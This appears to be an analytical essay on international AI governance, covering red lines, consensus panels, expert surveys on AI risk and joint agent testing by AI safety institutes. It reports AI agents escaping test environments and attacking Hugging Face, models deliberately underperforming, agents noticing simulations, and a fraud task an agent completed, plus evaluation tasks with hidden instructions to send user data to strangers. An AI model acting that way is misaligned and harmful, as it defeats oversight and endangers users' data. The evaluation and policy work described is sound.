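NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money, attendees and some of its leaders. Bommasani thinks the conference could handle this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. That may be optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to somebody else, but a threshold for frontier models would affect every large AI company, and many of the people who best understand the tests work for those companies. One of his smaller suggestions, to hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after, looks easier. The surveys would at least show whether discussion brings researchers closer together.

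Other scientists have proposed limits directly. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together researchers from China and the West, met in Beijing. Participants including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed a statement with five red lines. Two were that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and that none should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The other three concerned seeking power, carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously, and deceiving developers or regulators about any of the other red lines.

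Prominent scientists from rival countries signed the statement's list of unacceptable behaviours, but that doesn't show they could agree on when a system has crossed a line. The red line on cyberattacks covers attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and two signatories could reasonably disagree about whether that attack was serious enough to cross it.

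### Can an assessor write rules and stay neutral?

Bengio has argued against prescription, saying that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. If the people who write an assessment also set a pass mark, a company that failed would have a reason to attack the assessment, and governments would fight harder over who got to write it. Bommasani also thinks the International AI Safety Report should remain a summary of evidence, but on the more practical ground that it already takes over a hundred people many months to produce.

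The IPCC is a partial counterexample. Its inventory methods have been binding for years without obvious damage to its assessments, but a separate task force writes them and they set no limits on emissions. The ICRP does recommend limits on radiation exposure, and American regulators still proposed to keep its model of cancer risk after the president challenged it in 2025.

Avoiding prescriptions doesn't guarantee acceptance either. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel, even though the panel's reports have to be non-prescriptive. So the worry about neutrality is a good reason for the people who assess the evidence not to set pass marks, but a much weaker reason for them not to describe a sound test.

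### Does consensus settle on the mildest claim?

A second objection is that experts who must agree will say only what the most cautious of them accepts. Bommasani, who supports consensus, acknowledges this problem in the IPCC's work. He cites Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) and Anthony Patt (1999) for the concern that seeking agreement favours quantified expected outcomes and plays down extreme ones. The IPCC's record on sea level gives this concern some support. The problem could be worse for AI, because experts disagree most about the extreme risks, which is where regulators most need criteria.

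How strict a limit a panel can agree on depends on its decision rule. Suppose five experts would limit a model's biological uplift to 2, 4, 5, 8 and 15 percentage points (the figures are invented). The stricter experts would accept a loose limit rather than have none, but nobody will sign a limit stricter than their own. The strictest limit that all five will sign is then 15 points, while the strictest that a majority will sign is 5. If the panel instead published all five numbers with reasons, a regulator could see that 15 was unusual and ask the expert who chose it to explain.

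Consensus hasn't always been mild. The Singapore participants agreed that existing tests can't rule out a harmful capability, which is a harsh verdict on an industry that relies on those tests. But their statement didn't block any products, whereas a limit would have. The ICRP, whose main commission is small, has recommended strict limits and tightened them. The objection therefore applies to requiring unanimity from people who represent companies or governments, and applies less to a small independent commission that is allowed to vote.

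### Would early criteria fix weak tests in place?

Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work. The pace of AI gives the warning some force. If the length of tasks that agents can handle doubles every seven months, then over the two years that the EU code's chairs suggested between reviews it grows by a factor of

2^(24/7) ≈ 10.8.

A test whose hardest tasks were just beyond the best agents at the start would be far too easy by the end. If it were revised every three months, the NIH's pace after 1978, the growth between revisions would be about 35% (2^(3/7) ≈ 1.35). The test could remain hard enough through that growth if its designers had included some harder tasks. The solution is therefore partly administrative, though frequent revision is expensive and companies would complain, with some justification, that the requirements kept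 changing.

The EU code requires "state-of-the-art" methods instead of naming tests, which works only if people can agree on what the state of the art is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to examine the code's requirement to model how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm and how likely that is. The paper found no consensus on the best methods. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and combine the probability of each step, but nobody can list a general-purpose AI system's possible failures in advance.

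Having no official test also has a drawback, because developers are already deciding what to release and their own tests become the standard by default. A poor official test with a fixed expiry date may be easier to get rid of than a poor company test that nobody outside the company has seen.

### How far experts agree about the risks

All these arguments depend on how much AI experts agree. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 risks and was highest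 for dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and fell to 9% for AI misalignment.

These figures are alarming, but "catastrophe" was defined broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy. If a life is worth $10 million, close to the value American agencies use, a million deaths amount to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Two experts who both answered 10% may have been imagining very different events. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

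The experts also disagreed about priorities. When each chose three top concerns, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

A larger survey seems to point the other way. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%. In a separate question, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

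The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. Someone could believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry most about fraud, which is happening now. The surveys also sampled different people. Participants in the Delphi study rated risks in which they had expertise, while respondents to the other survey only needed to have written a paper about AI. Fewer than one in ten of those invited to the other survey replied, and they did so two years before AI agents escaped from test environments.

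Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. This suggests that discussion would reduce the disagreement, but the evidence is not conclusive, because people who were already worried are more likely to have read about the subject.

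Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, both at Princeton, argue that AI is a "normal" technology and are sceptical of scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. Kapoor was in the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Their participation shows that sceptics and people who fear extinction can contribute to the same account of the evidence, though the two may not have endorsed every sentence. Sceptics and people who fear extinction would probably find it harder to agree on a pass mark, because they differ on how much harm a delay would do and how much danger it would avert.

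### Agreement on research priorities and on proof

Experts agree fairly well on what to study, although the data are thin. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 did so. Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. The survey ranked the areas by multiplying the two average scores, and six of the top ten involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

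The exact order means little, because a single rating could change it. The top area, predicting how capabilities emerge as models grow, scored 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25, but only three people had rated its importance. If one of them had given it 4 instead of 5, it would have scored 4.67 × 4.25, or about 19.8, and dropped to third.

Respondents also thought eight areas were important but beyond the reach of $10 million in two years, and these are more interesting for assurance. They include understanding how models reason and eliciting the knowledge they contain. Such research might let a regulator check a model's goals without relying on its behaviour in tests.

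Support for safety practices is even stronger. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reported answers from 51 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups. On average, they agreed with each of 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. For several practices, including dangerous capability evaluations and outside audits, 98% agreed. But someone can support an audit without having a view on what result should stop a release.

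Experts agree less when they are asked about limits. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts in the autumn of 2024 to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. Most thought that a company should disclose when it had crossed one. But they didn't agree on what else the company should do, or on how to justify a particular threshold. Schuett and colleagues add that their questions may have made thresholds seem more desirable to participants than they otherwise would have.

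None of these surveys included a direct question about what evidence would prove that a system is aligned. Companies haven't answered that question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises one developer for not describing what evidence would be enough to show that its safeguards against misalignment work. The developer lists possible checks, such as training an AI agent to misbehave and seeing whether monitors catch it with "a high recall rate". This test is sensible, but an inspector couldn't use it to fail a developer without a number for "high".

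### The same people on several bodies

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sat on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus and helped lead the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter. He is also a member of the EU's scientific panel and co-wrote the proposal for the Commission on Frontier AI.

The overlap goes well beyond Bengio. Three of the other 13 members of the 2026 Singapore committee, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers to that year's International AI Safety Report. Casper and Mindermann also worked on the report, and their text draws on it. The surveys aren't fully separate either. At least six of the report's writers are named as authors of the Delphi study, and many of that study's authors were among the experts who answered it.

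There is a good case for some overlap in membership. Few people know both the technical evidence and how governments work, so excluding anyone who had served elsewhere would deprive a new body of much of the available expertise. Shared members also apply lessons from one document to another. The EU code requires testers to guard against models that deliberately underperform, a problem its drafters would have known well from the research. If every body started from scratch, regulators might have to reconcile four definitions of loss of control.

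The cost is that agreement between the bodies is weaker evidence than it looks. Statisticians have a formula for this. If n estimates have errors with an average correlation of r, averaging them is as informative as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Suppose four reports have a correlation of 0.5, an invented figure, because they share people and sources. They are worth 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6 independent reports. A regulator who counted them as four would be too confident, whether they were too alarmed or too relaxed.

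Bengio can consistently refuse to prescribe at the UN and write rules for the EU, because he had a different mandate in each place. But a company that disliked the EU's rules could point out that one of their drafters also leads two of the main assessments of the evidence for them. If the company discredited him, it would damage several bodies at once.

Removing Bengio from some of these roles would help with appearances, but the field would still be small. It would probably do more good for each body to publish its members' other roles and choose some reviewers who have served on none of the other bodies. Engineers and statisticians from aviation or medicine could judge a test protocol without being experts on AI.

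### A separate body for test methods

There is a middle position between asking assessment bodies for criteria and leaving the job to companies. One body would assess the evidence, another would turn it into test methods, and governments would set the pass marks. Ho and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2023. Alongside their commission, they suggested an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.

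One of their models was the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Countries prohibit flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification, so governments have a strong reason to meet ICAO's standards. Countries could similarly refuse AI products from places that ignored the new body's standards. Ho and colleagues expected international standard-setting to be slow, and saw a case for starting with the few countries that host frontier developers. Such a group could agree sooner but might find it harder to enlist others later.

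A group of governments has already started work on the methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was founded in November 2024, and its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports the official explanation that the new name reflects a "re-focus" on testing and evaluation methods. Whatever the political reasons for dropping "safety", the new name describes fairly well what a body for test methods would do.

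The network has made some progress. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement from a meeting in San Diego. These include that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, report enough for others to repeat the work, include estimates of uncertainty and consider different languages. The members also agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but not on how to do so. NIST (2026), the parent of the American institute, was more guarded. It called the result a "preliminary consensus" and said that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

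In July 2026 the members of NAAIMES completed the network's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Much of it would be useful in a regulation. It recommends that testers define exactly what a test is meant to measure, check that the model hasn't seen the questions in training, and record every change made to get better performance from the model. If another AI model grades the answers, testers should compare a representative sample of its grades with human judgments. The document also warns that automation can lead people to measure whatever is easy to score automatically.

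However, it covers only existing automated tests, most of which measure capabilities. It excludes attacks on safeguards, studies of human uplift, tests of agents, tests of a model's propensities, and the interpretation of results. Propensities are what a model tends to do when it has a choice, so excluding them leaves out most of what a test of alignment would have to measure. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

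The network's methods are most likely to gain legal force through the EU. The EU's AI Office belongs to the network and enforces the AI Act. The guidance notes that the EU code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The AI Office could treat the network's methods as evidence of the state of the art without a change in the law.

### What the joint tests found

The institutes have also run tests together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first test, held in November 2024, as a "proof-of-concept" led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United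 States isn't among the participants named for the second test or the third.

The third and most ambitious test had two strands of work with AI agents, one on cybersecurity and the other on fraud and leaks of sensitive information (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The European Commission's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), so at least one regulator has practical experience of these methods.

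To test for fraud and data leaks, the institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction to send the user's data to a stranger. People graded all the results, and two other AI models graded them separately.

The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. In the previous exercise, which tested conversation, the best scores were about 99%. The models and tasks were different, but the gap suggests that a model that behaves well in conversation won't necessarily do so when it can take actions.

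Those pass rates would be a poor basis for a safety threshold, because an agent could fail by doing harm, but also by refusing an innocent task or being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in such failures of execution. An agent that used the tools badly but never leaked anything could therefore score worse than a skilful one that sometimes did. A regulator would need separate scores for harm and usefulness.

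Grading was a bigger problem. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient. If human graders passed an agent on 46% of tasks, and an AI grader disagreed on 15%, always in the agent's favour, the agent's score from the AI grader would be 61%. With a pass mark of 50%, the agent would fail under the human graders and pass under the AI grader.

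People also disagreed with each other about whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, and whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. A follow-up, Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, again attributes some inconsistencies in grading to differing opinions about a task and its context.

The agents sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation. In the English-language tests, the institutes found at least two such cases for the larger model and five for the smaller. One agent was told to invent a false identity and use it to apply for a Social Security number. It complied, but advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". A regulator would have to decide whether this was a failure, since the agent did what a fraudster would want but had apparently concluded that the situation wasn't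 real.

Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once, and they caution against reading much into exact figures. For a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 8 percentage points.

Reducing it to 2 points would take about 2,400 tasks in each language. With nine languages and two models, that makes about 43,000 results to grade. At ten minutes each, grading them would take one person 7,200 hours, or roughly four years of work. The institutes would therefore have to rely mainly on AI graders, which they have just shown to be unreliable, and use people to check a sample and correct for the errors.

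More data also would not settle the dispute about the patient's name. The institutes could write a test based on either answer, but a health or privacy regulator would have to tell them which to use.
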